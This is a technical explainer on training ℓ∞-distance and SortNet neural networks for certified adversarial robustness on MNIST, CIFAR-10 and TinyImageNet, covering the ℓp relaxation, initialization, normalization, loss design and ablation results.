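The margin is negative for a misclassified image. The loss falls steadily as the margin grows, until the margin reaches the hinge threshold θ. Beyond that point, the image no longer affects training. If the loss were zero on every training image, the network would certify the whole training set at every radius below θ/2.

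Brau and colleagues derive the hinge loss from certified accuracy, which counts the images whose margin exceeds a fixed value, and they use that value as the loss's threshold θ. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, θ would be 16/255, but Zhang and colleagues chose 80/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they chose 0.9 rather than 0.6. With θ = 80/255, an image with a margin of 0.2 is already certified at 8/255 but still has a loss of about 0.11, so training keeps increasing its margin.

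The networks are fully connected, with five layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. Every hidden layer has 5,120 neurons, and the last layer has one neuron per class. This gives the CIFAR-10 network about 121 million weights. Zhang and colleagues later reused these sizes for SortNet. Training uses batches of 512 images and the Adam optimizer, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradient.

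### One weight per neuron

Suppose a neuron has weights w = (0.2, 0.9, 0.7), no bias and the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.9). The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the neuron outputs the largest, 0.5. A small increase in the second weight increases the output by the same amount, while small changes to the other two weights have no effect. The gradient is (0, 1, 0) with respect to the weights and (0, −1, 0) with respect to the inputs. Backpropagation therefore reaches only one weight of this neuron and only one neuron in the layer below, which also passes the gradient to only one weight and one input.

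The hinge loss depends on two scores, those of the correct class and its strongest rival. The gradient from each score follows a single path through the network and reaches one weight per layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, one image can therefore change at most 12 of the 121 million weights, leaving aside any normalization between layers. Even if all 50,000 training images changed different weights, a full pass through the data (an epoch) would change at most 600,000 of them, or 0.5%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' observation that less than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch when they trained directly from random weights.

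Morphological networks have the same problem. Their neurons compute the maximum or minimum of xᵢ + wᵢ over all inputs. An ℓ∞-distance neuron is similar, because |xᵢ − wᵢ| is the larger of xᵢ − wᵢ and wᵢ − xᵢ. *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent* (2024) points out that a weight that never contributes to a maximum never changes, so a poor starting value can be permanent. In a distance neuron, this happens to weights that stay close to their inputs. The paper also predicts that stacks of morphological layers will be hard to train, because each layer passes on an unreliable signal.

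Fotopoulos and Maragos (2025), in *Training Deep Morphological Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, argue that the gradients of morphological networks are uninformative as well as sparse, since such a network can match a function's values closely without matching its slopes. Even when the best correction would be to change many units of a lower layer slightly, the gradient points to only one.

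### The ℓp relaxation

The remedy is to train with a smoother distance. Zhang and colleagues replace every ℓ∞ distance in the network with the ℓp distance ‖x − w‖p and raise p during training. The derivative with respect to the weight wᵢ has absolute value

( |xᵢ − wᵢ| / ‖x − w‖p )^(p−1)

and is positive if wᵢ is larger than xᵢ. For finite p, every weight that differs from its input has a nonzero gradient. The table gives the gradients for the neuron above.

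| Distance | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ | Gradient for w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | −0.49 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| p = 8 | −0.028 | 0.985 | −0.002 |
| p = ∞ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient spreads across more coordinates when more of them have differences close to the largest one. At p = 8, a coordinate whose difference is 90% of the largest gets 48% of the largest gradient. At p = 100 it gets 0.003%, and at p = 1000 even a coordinate whose difference is 99% of the largest gets only 0.004%.

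On CIFAR-10, training runs for 100 epochs at p = 8. Over the next 650 epochs p rises exponentially to 1000, doubling about every 93 epochs, and the last 50 epochs use the ℓ∞ distance. For MNIST the three phases last 50, 300 and 50 epochs. At p = 1000, the ℓp distance over 5,120 coordinates exceeds the ℓ∞ distance by at most 0.9%, so the final switch changes each neuron's output very little. The switch is still necessary for the certificate, because layers of ℓp distances are not 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

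The relaxation also needs unusual Adam settings, which Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper on boosting these networks. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the root of its average squared gradient plus a small constant, so weights with tiny gradients can still take steps of normal size unless the constant outweighs the gradients. At large p most gradients are close to zero, and the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ would nearly stop those weights from changing, so they use 10⁻¹⁰. They also average the squared gradients over roughly the last 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, because the network's function changes as p rises and old gradients become misleading.

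An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 19.7 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 17.4 seconds for interval bound propagation. All 800 epochs take a little over four hours.

Research on morphological networks has turned to softer operations too. Fotopoulos and Maragos (2026), in *Correlational Training of Morphological Neural Networks*, replace the maximum of xᵢ + wᵢ with

c + τ · log Σ exp((xᵢ + wᵢ)/τ)

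where c shifts the output and τ sets the softness. As τ goes to 0, the expression becomes the ordinary maximum plus c. Softening alone did not train these networks well, so they also replaced the gradient of each weight. Their update uses the covariance, across a batch, between an input and the desired change in the neuron's output. A weight grows if its input tends to be high when the output should rise, even if that input is far from being the maximum.

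With this update, the accuracy of a small MNIST network rose from 62.46% to 95.30%. On CIFAR-10, a transformer with morphological layers improved from 63.96% to 70.20%, but the same transformer with ordinary layers reached 81.08%. The image networks kept τ = 1 throughout because the hard maximum was less competitive, and Fotopoulos and Maragos describe moving from soft to hard operations as an open problem. Gradually increasing p is one way to make that transition.

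Their soft maximum has an advantage over the ℓp distance for certification because it is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm for every τ, since its derivatives with respect to the inputs are positive and sum to 1. However, their networks also multiply the inputs by learned factors, which a certificate would have to account for, and the experiments measure only clean accuracy. *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST using an algorithm designed for sparse gradients.

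### Outputs that drift upward

An ordinary neuron with random weights is as likely to give a negative output as a positive one. A distance is never negative, so the outputs of a distance layer have a positive mean, which the next layer increases further. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution and the input is all zeros, a neuron in the first layer outputs the largest absolute value among its d weights, which is about

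√(2 log d)

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, this is about 4. The second layer then receives inputs near 4 and produces outputs near 8, and the values keep growing roughly linearly with depth.

The drift also makes the extra layers redundant at the start of training. Once the inputs exceed nearly all the weights, the absolute value no longer matters and the neuron computes the maximum of xᵢ − wᵢ. Fotopoulos and Maragos show that a stack of such layers is equivalent to a single layer, because a maximum of shifted maxima is again a maximum of shifted inputs. A deep distance network with drifting outputs would therefore start out with little more expressive power than a two-layer network.

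Batch normalization is the standard way to control the scale of a layer's outputs. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean output over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the neuron's Lipschitz constant, but dividing by the standard deviation can change it. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, makes the neuron five times as sensitive. Five hidden layers normalized this way could magnify a perturbation 3,125 times, and the certified radius for a given margin would shrink by the same factor.

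Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but leave out the division and the learned rescaling that usually follows it. They apply this mean-shift normalization after every hidden layer but not after the last. At test time, a fixed running average replaces the batch mean and acts as the neuron's bias, so the hidden neurons need no separate bias.

### Starting deep networks as shallow ones

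Even with the relaxation and mean-shift normalization, adding layers eventually made training worse. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two ways of choosing the initial weights.

| Layers | Training images, random start | Training images, identity start | Test images, random start | Test images, identity start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.01% | 65.93% | 55.76% | 56.56% |
| 6 | 63.46% | 65.51% | 55.85% | 56.80% |
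| 7 | 63.82% | 66.58% | 56.77% | 57.06% |
| 8 | 63.46% | 67.11% | 56.72% | 56.64% |
| 9 | 61.57% | 67.52% | 55.94% | 57.01% |
| 10 | 58.72% | 68.84% | 55.04% | 57.18% |

A randomly initialized ℓ∞-distance network with ten layers fits the training images less well than one with seven. Overfitting cannot explain this, because it would raise training accuracy. A lack of expressive power cannot explain it either, because the deeper network could copy the shallower one and pass the result unchanged through its extra layers. The same observation about conventional networks led to residual networks, in which a block can easily leave its input unchanged.

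A distance layer can do the same without a residual connection, by using large negative weights to copy its inputs. Zhang and colleagues first draw all weights from a standard normal distribution. In each layer with as many outputs as inputs, they then set the weight between input j and neuron j to −10. The difference at coordinate j becomes xⱼ + 10, which is usually much larger than the other differences, so the neuron outputs approximately xⱼ + 10. Mean-shift normalization then removes the 10. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the four middle layers use this initialization.

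The weight must also be large enough to dominate under the ℓ8 distance, where all 5,120 coordinates contribute to the sum. For an input of zeros, the diagonal weight contributes 10⁸ to the sum of eighth powers, and the other 5,119 coordinates together add about 5 × 10⁵. The output is then about 10.007, so the copy is nearly exact.

The identity start would be a poor choice without the relaxation, because only the diagonal weights would have a gradient under the ℓ∞ distance. At p = 8, the gradient for a coordinate with a difference of 1 is about 10⁻⁷ times the diagonal one, but Adam can scale it up to a useful step.

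With this start, training accuracy rises to 68.84% at ten layers. Test accuracy rises only slightly, from 56.56% with five layers to 57.18% with ten, so the added depth mainly helps the network fit the training images. The comparison measures only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether depth improves the certificates.

### Weight decay for a distance

Weight decay is a common way to limit overfitting. At each step it shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, which amounts to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights. For an ordinary neuron this makes sense, because the product of the ℓ2 norms of x and w bounds the neuron's weighted sum. For a distance neuron, the corresponding bound is

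‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖∞ + ‖w‖∞

so the ℓ∞ norm of the weights is the natural quantity to limit. A zero weight also has a different meaning here. In an ordinary neuron it switches an input off, but in a distance neuron it leaves a difference of |xᵢ|, which can still be the largest. If decay pulled all weights to zero, every neuron in a layer would compute the same function, ‖x‖∞ plus a constant.

During the relaxation, Zhang and colleagues penalise the squared ℓp norm, using the current value of p. Each weight then changes by

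Δwᵢ = −λ · ( |wᵢ| / ‖w‖p )^(p−2) · wᵢ

with λ = 0.005. At p = 2, the factor in brackets disappears and the formula gives ordinary weight decay. At larger p the decay concentrates on the largest weights. For w = (−10, 1) and p = 8, the first weight shrinks at almost the full rate and the second at a millionth of it. Ordinary decay would shrink both by the same fraction.

### The CIFAR-10 ablation

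To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues trained the six-layer CIFAR-10 network with different parts of the recipe and tested it at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation, identity start or weight decay | 28.21% | 8.42% | 7.02% |
| ℓp relaxation | 55.63% | 35.28% | 32.56% |
| ℓp relaxation, identity start | 56.15% | 35.96% | 32.71% |
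| ℓp relaxation, identity start, ℓ2 weight decay | 53.64% | 32.12% | 29.01% |
| ℓp relaxation, identity start, ℓp weight decay | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |

The relaxation accounts for 25.5 of the 26.3 percentage points gained in certified accuracy. Identity initialization adds only 0.15 points. This is consistent with the depth experiment, in which six layers still trained fairly well from a random start. The initialization mattered far more for the hybrid network, which has a conventional classifier on top.

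Ordinary weight decay lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, while the ℓp version raises it by 0.6. A gain this small could be partly due to chance. In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which used a different loss, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.37 points between runs at the more stable settings. They left ℓp weight decay out of that later recipe for simplicity, but kept the relaxation, mean-shift normalization and identity initialization. The ablation does not test mean-shift normalization separately, so its contribution is unknown.

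The complete 2021 recipe still fits the training data poorly. The six-layer network classifies only 65.51% of its training images correctly, although CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a sufficiently wide distance network to certify every training image. The network's width may explain part of the shortfall, since the nearest-neighbour construction with six layers needs about three times as much. But the hinge loss was also far from its minimum. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training for their 2022 paper, only 1.62% of the training images ended with a margin above θ.

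## How the relaxation inflates the Lipschitz constant, and the loss that compensates

Even after 4,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, five times the usual number, fewer than 2.5% of the training images had a margin above the hinge threshold θ. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* traces the problem to the ℓp relaxation. Training hardly works without the relaxation, but a relaxed network is no longer 1-Lipschitz, so a large margin early in training is poor evidence of robustness. A new loss function that accounts for this raised certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% on the same architecture.

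### The Lipschitz constant of an ℓp-distance layer

Let u(x) = ‖x − w‖p + b be a relaxed neuron with d inputs, and let δ be a perturbation that moves no input by more than ε. The triangle inequality gives

|u(x + δ) − u(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖p ≤ (d·ε^p)^(1/p) = d^(1/p) · ε

The second step holds because ‖δ‖p is the p-th root of a sum of d terms, each at most ε^p. Every neuron in the layer satisfies the same bound, so the layer is d^(1/p)-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. The constant cannot be lower, because if every input exceeds its weight by t and then rises by ε, the distance grows from d^(1/p)·t to d^(1/p)·(t + ε). The constant is √d at p = 2, which is the conversion factor between Euclidean and ℓ∞ certificates, and it falls to 1 as p → ∞.

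Constants multiply across layers. The CIFAR-10 network has one layer with 3,072 inputs and five with 5,120, so its bound is

(3072 · 5120⁵)^(1/p)

The table follows this bound through the 800-epoch schedule of the 2021 recipe.

| p | Epoch | Bound for one layer with 5,120 inputs | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 100 | 2.91 | 568 |
| 20 | about 223 | 1.53 | 12.6 |
| 100 | about 440 | 1.09 | 1.7 |
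| 1000 | 750 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

Since such a product can overstate the true constant, Zhang and colleagues also measured how steep trained networks are. With the final weights and p set back to 8, they ran a 20-step PGD attack on each test image to search for the perturbation of size 1/255 that changed some score the most. For a network trained with the hinge loss, the change averaged 123.5 times the size of the perturbation and was at most 168.4 times. For a network trained with the new loss, the average was 121.5 and the maximum 183.4. The true factors may be higher, since the attack can miss the worst perturbation. An average of 123.5 is equivalent to a magnification of about 2.2 per layer, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2.9.

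These measurements are of the final weights, and the network is much less steep when training begins. The identity initialization makes the four middle layers copy their inputs almost exactly, so only the first and last layers can magnify a perturbation much, which keeps the initial Lipschitz constant below about 10. Training must produce the rest of the final constant, which is unsurprising because a steeper network can reach larger margins and the hinge loss does not penalize steepness.

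### Margins that disappear as p rises

If scores can change 120 times as fast as the input, a perturbation of a third of a brightness level can erase a margin of 80/255. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the same margin certifies a radius of 40/255.

Raising p makes the network flatter and shrinks its margins. Suppose a neuron has 5,120 inputs. For one image, the inputs match the neuron's weights exactly, and for another, they all differ from the weights by 0.1. The neuron's outputs for the two images differ by 0.29 at p = 8, but only by 0.1 under the ℓ∞ distance. Each further layer can reduce the difference again. In the 4,000-epoch run, the share of images above θ dropped sharply once p began to rise and did not recover during the relaxation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the early phase matters so much because gradients become sparse at large p, which makes it hard to improve the weights.

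The CIFAR-10 training set allows large margins. Yang and colleagues found that any two of its images from different classes are at least 54/255 apart. The nearest-neighbour network therefore gives every training image a margin of at least 54/255, more than three times what certification at 8/255 requires.

When nearly every margin is below θ, the maximum in the hinge loss has almost no effect:

average of max(θ − margin, 0) ≈ θ − average margin

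The threshold is then an added constant, and training maximizes the average margin regardless of ε. The average can rise while the number of certified images falls. For example, certification at ε = 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, so two images with margins of 20/255 are both certified. If their margins change to 50/255 and −5/255, the average rises to 22.5/255, but the second image is misclassified and only the first is certified.

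Zhang and colleagues found that lowering θ to 48/255 or less reduced certified accuracy even on the training images. At p = 8, a steep network can easily produce margins above a low threshold, and images whose margins exceed it no longer affect training. Their margins then collapse as p rises. A threshold of 80/255, ten times ε, lets more images affect training in the early phase, but the loss then hardly depends on ε in the later phase.

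### The combined loss

The new loss for an image x with correct class y is

λ · CE(s·g(x), y) + min( max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1 )

where g(x) is the list of class scores and CE is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

CE(z, y) = log(Σ exp(zᵢ)) − z_y

With two classes, the first term, cross-entropy, is λ·log(1 + exp(−s·margin)). It falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so it has no threshold that a steep network could pass too early. Its gradient also depends on all the scores, while the hinge loss uses only those of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. However, cross-entropy doesn't depend on ε and still favors increasing margins that are already large enough to certify, so it suits the early phase better than the final one.

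The scale s is a single number trained along with the weights. A conventional network can enlarge its scores through its last-layer weights, but the slope of an ℓ∞-distance network is fixed. Suppose the correct class scores 0.2 more than each of nine rivals, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.1. At s = 1, cross-entropy converts these scores to a probability of only 12% for the correct class, barely above chance. At s = 20, the probability is 86%. The scale starts at 1 and learns at a fifth of the usual rate, because it affects the whole output and large steps could destabilize training. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so the scale can be dropped after training.

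*Pay attention to your loss* (2021), a study of 1-Lipschitz classifiers, explains why this scale matters. For a network with one output f(x), a label y of 1 or −1 and a small scale τ, the cross-entropy is approximately

log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2

Minimizing this expression maximizes the average of y·f(x), the two-class counterpart of the average margin. A scale that is too small therefore causes the same problem as a hinge threshold that is too large. At the other extreme, 1-Lipschitz networks can approach the clean accuracy of unconstrained ones but are less robust.

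The second term of the combined loss is a clipped hinge loss. It equals 1 for every misclassified image, falls in a straight line as the margin grows from 0 to θ, and is 0 above that. An ordinary hinge loss divided by θ would keep rising for negative margins, reaching 2 at a margin of −θ and 3 at −2θ. Clipping removes the gradient for misclassified images, for which Zhang and colleagues give three reasons:

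- Cross-entropy already trains the network to classify these images correctly, and its gradient is more informative.
- Late in training, when p is large, an image that is still misclassified has little chance of becoming robust, so it is better to concentrate on the others.
- Certified accuracy counts a failure once, however badly the network misclassifies the image, and the clipped loss is closer to this measure.

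As the weight λ falls, the emphasis shifts from the first term to the second. For ε = 8/255, λ stays at 0.1 while p = 8, then decays exponentially to 0.0005 as p rises to 1000, roughly in inverse proportion to p. Even a weight of 0.1 matters early in training, because a randomly initialized network misclassifies about 90% of the images and only the cross-entropy term can correct them. In the last 50 epochs, which use the ℓ∞ distance, λ is 0, so misclassified images no longer influence training.

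Earlier methods such as TRADES also combine cross-entropy with a robustness term. According to Zhang and colleagues, TRADES responded to a supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness, while their own loss addresses an optimization difficulty. The new loss leaves the relaxed network about as steep as before (the measured averages are 123.5 and 121.5), but it makes training depend less on the size of the margins while the network is steep.

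### Old and new loss on the same architecture

Zhang and colleagues kept the 2021 architectures and reported the median of eight runs. Where the earlier paper had no result, they trained networks with its recipe and searched for the best θ.

| Dataset and ε | Best θ, old loss | Best θ, new loss | Certified accuracy, old loss | Certified accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 97.70% | 97.95% |
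| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 92.64% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32/255 | 20/255 | 50.94% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80/255 | 48/255 | 33.30% | 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 128/255 | 80/255 | 19.28% | 29.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain grows with ε, from 3.2 percentage points at ε = 2/255 to 9.8 at ε = 16/255. MNIST had little room for improvement. The best thresholds for CIFAR-10 fell by about 40%. The threshold for ε = 8/255 is now below 54/255, so a 1-Lipschitz network could reach it on every training image.

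The new networks are more robust, not just easier to certify. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* tested both versions with 100 PGD steps. At 8/255, the old network's accuracy under attack was 36.19%, lower than the new network's certified accuracy of 40.06%. At 2/255, the figures were 51.55% and 54.12%. The gap between PGD and certified accuracy also narrowed at 8/255, from 2.9 to 1.8 points.

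Clean accuracy hardly changed at 2/255, where it went from 60.33% to 60.61%, but at 8/255 it fell from 56.80% to 54.30%.

The comparison at 8/255 is not perfectly controlled, because the new network trained for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, with a higher initial learning rate (0.03 instead of 0.02) and without ℓp weight decay. Zhang and colleagues trained a version for 800 epochs that reached 39.61% certified and 54.52% clean accuracy, so the extra epochs account for less than half a point of the 6.8-point gain.

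### Which part of the loss matters

Zhang and colleagues compared five losses on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, each with its own best settings. The "shifted" cross-entropy subtracts θ from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, which makes it a smooth version of the hinge loss.

| Loss | Best settings | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
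| Cross-entropy | s = 1 | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Shifted cross-entropy | θ = 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, constant λ | θ = 48/255, λ = 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, decaying λ | θ = 48/255, λ from 0.1 to 0 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy makes almost no difference to certified accuracy, possibly because cross-entropy at s = 1 is also nearly linear once the margins have shrunk to a few tenths or less, and so behaves much like the degenerate hinge loss. The largest gain, 4.3 points, comes from replacing the shifted cross-entropy with the combined loss at a constant λ. Clipping may account for much of this gain, since neither the hinge loss nor the shifted cross-entropy ignores misclassified images. But the comparison does not include cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge loss, so it cannot separate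 the effect of clipping from that of combining two losses.

Letting λ decay adds 0.8 points and makes the results less sensitive to the choice of λ. The results for constant λ are given below, with the spread measured as the standard deviation over five runs, in percentage points.

| Constant λ | Certified accuracy | Spread, certified | Clean accuracy | Spread, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | – | 10.0% | – |
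| 0.005 | 37.03% | 2.64 | 47.51% | 5.03 |
| 0.01 | 38.05% | 1.31 | 50.48% | 1.83 |
| 0.02 | 39.24% | 0.37 | 53.51% | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 38.82% | 0.14 | 56.50% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 37.67% | 0.25 | 58.99% | 0.35 |

Without cross-entropy (λ = 0), the network does no better than chance because the clipped hinge loss cannot correct misclassified images. Small positive values of λ make training unstable. At λ = 0.1, the network has higher clean and certified accuracy than the one trained with the hinge loss.

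The hinge threshold θ still matters with the full loss. Certified accuracy peaks at 40.06% for θ = 48/255 and stays above 39% between 40/255 and 64/255. At the old threshold of 80/255 it is 38.31%, so 5.0 of the 6.8 points do not depend on lowering θ. Accuracy falls faster at thresholds below 48/255, to 38.47% at 32/255 and 35.23% at 24/255. In theory, any threshold above 16/255 would be enough to certify the training images. Some of the extra margin probably helps because margins tend to be smaller on new images, but a high threshold may also still help because the relaxed network is steep.

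Other settings had less influence. Zhang and colleagues report that results are not sensitive to the initial and final values of the decaying λ. Averaging squared gradients in the Adam optimizer over about 50 or 200 steps, instead of 100, still gave 39.5% certified accuracy.

### TinyImageNet and the number of classes

The new loss worked poorly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In their paper on SortNet, a later generalization of ℓ∞-distance networks, Zhang and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-distance network with this loss for 1,000 epochs. They tried five initial values of λ, five final values, and four thresholds between 12/255 and 24/255. The best network had only 11.04% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

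The network's clean accuracy was 12.57% and its PGD accuracy 11.09%. It therefore withstood PGD on nearly 90% of the images it classified correctly, and its certificates covered almost all of those. Its main problem was that it misclassified most images even without a perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training method may not suit large datasets with very many classes, but they do not test this explanation separately. One possible reason is the loss. With TinyImageNet's 200 classes, a random network misclassifies about 99.5% of the images, and only the cross-entropy term can correct these errors while its weight steadily shrinks. TinyImageNet also has fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10 (500 instead of 5,000), and its images are larger.

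The loss is unlikely to be the only cause, because a nearly identical one worked better with a different architecture. A hybrid network of SortNet layers with a small conventional classifier on top reached 24.17% clean and 17.92% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. Its loss also combines cross-entropy with a hinge term that ignores misclassified images, but calculates the margin with interval bound propagation. The conventional classifier can rescale and combine features freely to separate the 200 classes, while in a pure distance network each class score must come from a single distance neuron.

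## Two extensions: neurons that weight sorted inputs, and a conventional classifier on top

Each neuron in an ℓ∞-distance network uses only the largest difference between its inputs and weights. SortNet neurons use all the differences, weighted by rank, while staying 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Hybrid networks replace only the last distance layer with a small conventional classifier, which interval bound propagation (IBP) then certifies.

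### The SortNet neuron

Zhang and colleagues introduced SortNet in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, after showing there that order statistics are what standard Lipschitz networks lack. A SortNet neuron computes

u(x) = wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)),  with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1

Here b is a vector with one entry per input, σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each coordinate, and sort arranges the results from largest to smallest. The weight w₁ multiplies the largest entry, whichever input it comes from.

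The neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose each input changes by at most ε. Adding b does not affect these changes, and σ cannot enlarge them, so each order statistic also changes by at most ε. The output then changes by at most (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)·ε, which is no more than ε. As with distance neurons, layers of any width and networks of any depth are also 1-Lipschitz.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron is the special case in which w = (1, 0, …, 0), σ is the absolute value and b is the negative of the distance neuron's weight vector. The sort then puts the largest absolute difference first, and w selects it.

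GroupSort sorts within groups, while SortNet sorts the whole list, so SortNet reproduces GroupSort by moving the groups far apart before sorting. For example, the list (1, 4, 3, 2) has two groups of two. Subtracting 10 from the second group gives (1, 4, −7, −8), which sorts to (4, 1, −7, −8). Adding the 10 back gives (4, 1, 3, 2), the same result as sorting each pair. In a network, later biases can absorb the added constants, so a SortNet of the same depth and width can reproduce any GroupSort network on a bounded set of inputs.

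If every input is its own group, sorting changes nothing and the neuron computes an ordinary weighted sum. Unlike a distance neuron, a SortNet neuron can therefore average two pixels exactly. SortNet is also more flexible than GroupSort because each neuron has its own vector b and thus its own ordering. One neuron can move an input to the end of its ordering, where a zero weight removes it, without affecting the other neurons in the layer.

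### Geometric weights and random masks

Separate orderings are expensive. A layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 neurons would have to sort 5,120 lists of 5,120 numbers for every image. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the weights in advance as a geometric series:

wᵢ = (1 − ρ)·ρ^(i−1),  with 0 ≤ ρ < 1

The weights sum to 1 − ρ^d, so they satisfy the Lipschitz condition. With ρ = 0, only the largest entry counts and the neuron is an ℓ∞-distance neuron. With ρ = 0.3, the first three weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063. The activation is the absolute value. Training adjusts only b, so the network has as many parameters as a distance network of the same size.

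For these weights, the sorted sum equals the expected value of a random maximum. Let x be a list of non-negative numbers, which the absolute value guarantees. A random mask keeps each entry with probability 1 − ρ, independently of the others, and replaces the rest with zero. The k-th largest entry becomes the maximum exactly when the mask keeps it and drops the k − 1 larger ones. This has probability (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1), which is the weight wₖ. If the mask drops everything, the maximum is 0 and contributes nothing. Therefore

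E[max sᵢxᵢ] = Σ (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1)·x₍ₖ₎ = wᵀ sort(x)

where sᵢ is 1 for a kept entry and 0 for a dropped one.

For x = (3, 1, 2) and ρ = 0.5, the sorted list is (3, 2, 1) and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.125. Averaging over the eight equally likely masks gives the same value.

| Mask | Number of masks | Maximum | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
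| Keeps the 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Drops the 3, keeps the 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Keeps only the 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Drops everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training can therefore draw one mask and take a maximum instead of sorting. Each step trains a random part of the network, which behaves as a smaller ℓ∞-distance network, so the ℓp relaxation and mean-shift normalization still apply. The procedure resembles dropout, and Zhang and colleagues suggest it may also reduce overfitting. The masks are applied to hidden units but not to pixels.

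Dropped units need no computation, so only about (1 − ρ)² of the work between two hidden layers remains, or 49% at ρ = 0.3. Groups of 32 images share a mask so that the computation runs efficiently on a graphics card, which hardly affects accuracy. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 14.0 seconds, compared with 18.9 for a distance network with the same layer sizes.

The identity is exact for one neuron with fixed inputs, but not for a whole network. For example, if a hidden value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of its absolute value is 1, but the absolute value of its average is 0. The network used at test time can therefore differ somewhat from the average of the random networks used in training. Zhang and colleagues compute the normalization means only after training, by passing the training set through the test-time network.

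At test time, the network calculates the weighted sums without masks, since random outputs would make the certificate probabilistic. It still doesn't need a full sort, because the weights shrink so quickly. Leaving out everything after the k largest entries changes a neuron's output by at most

ρ^k · ‖x‖∞

where x is the list of absolute values. Zhang and colleagues use k = 10. At ρ = 0.3, the error is at most six millionths of the largest entry. Even a larger error would not invalidate the certificate, because the remaining weights still sum to less than 1 and the shortened network is itself 1-Lipschitz. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes 8.0 seconds, against 1.7 for the distance network.

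### The effect of ρ

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the additional order statistics help by training CIFAR-10 networks with values of ρ from 0 to 0.5, eight times per value. They did this at ε = 2/255 and 8/255, each with and without a conventional classifier on top. Intermediate values gave the best certified accuracy in all four cases, usually around ρ = 0.3, and often beat ρ = 0 by more than five percentage points.

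That comparison overstates SortNet's advantage over the best distance networks. At 8/255, SortNet's median certified accuracy over eight runs is 40.08%, but the distance network trained with the 2022 loss had already reached a median of 40.06%. At 2/255, SortNet raises certified accuracy more clearly, from 54.12% to 56.22%. The distance networks in the ablation used SortNet's training recipe, which omits the identity initialization and runs for 3,000 epochs. Training that long without masks may cause overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that extending the 2022 recipe to 3,000 epochs did not help the distance network and sometimes made it worse.

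They also shortened SortNet's training to 1,800 epochs, which takes less total time than the 2022 recipe. Certified accuracy was then 56.05% at 2/255 and 39.81% at 8/255, so the gain at the smaller radius does not depend on longer training.

With a positive ρ, a neuron that copies one input passes on only a fraction 1 − ρ of that input's changes, or 70% at ρ = 0.3. This shrinks margins, which may explain why the best SortNet at 8/255 used only ρ = 0.15. The layer below can compensate by providing duplicates. At ρ = 0.3, three identical units at the top of the sorted list raise the fraction to 97.3%, but the duplicates use up width.

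### A conventional classifier on top of the distance layers

Zhang and colleagues introduced the hybrid network in their 2021 paper on ℓ∞-distance neurons. They argued that a Lipschitz bound over the whole input space is a strong restriction when robustness matters only near real images. They replaced the last distance layer with a conventional network that has 512 hidden units, a tanh activation and one output per class. The remaining distance layers, called the backbone, turn an image x into features g(x), and the conventional network h turns those features into class scores.

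Half the margin no longer certifies the prediction, because h can magnify changes by any factor. But the backbone is still 1-Lipschitz, so if no pixel moves by more than ε, no feature does either. Every perturbed image therefore has features in the cube

‖z − g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

and it is enough to show that h gives the correct class throughout this cube. IBP does this by starting from the interval g(x)ᵢ ± ε for each feature. Its bounds can loosen only in the two layers of h, whereas in an ordinary network they can loosen in every layer.

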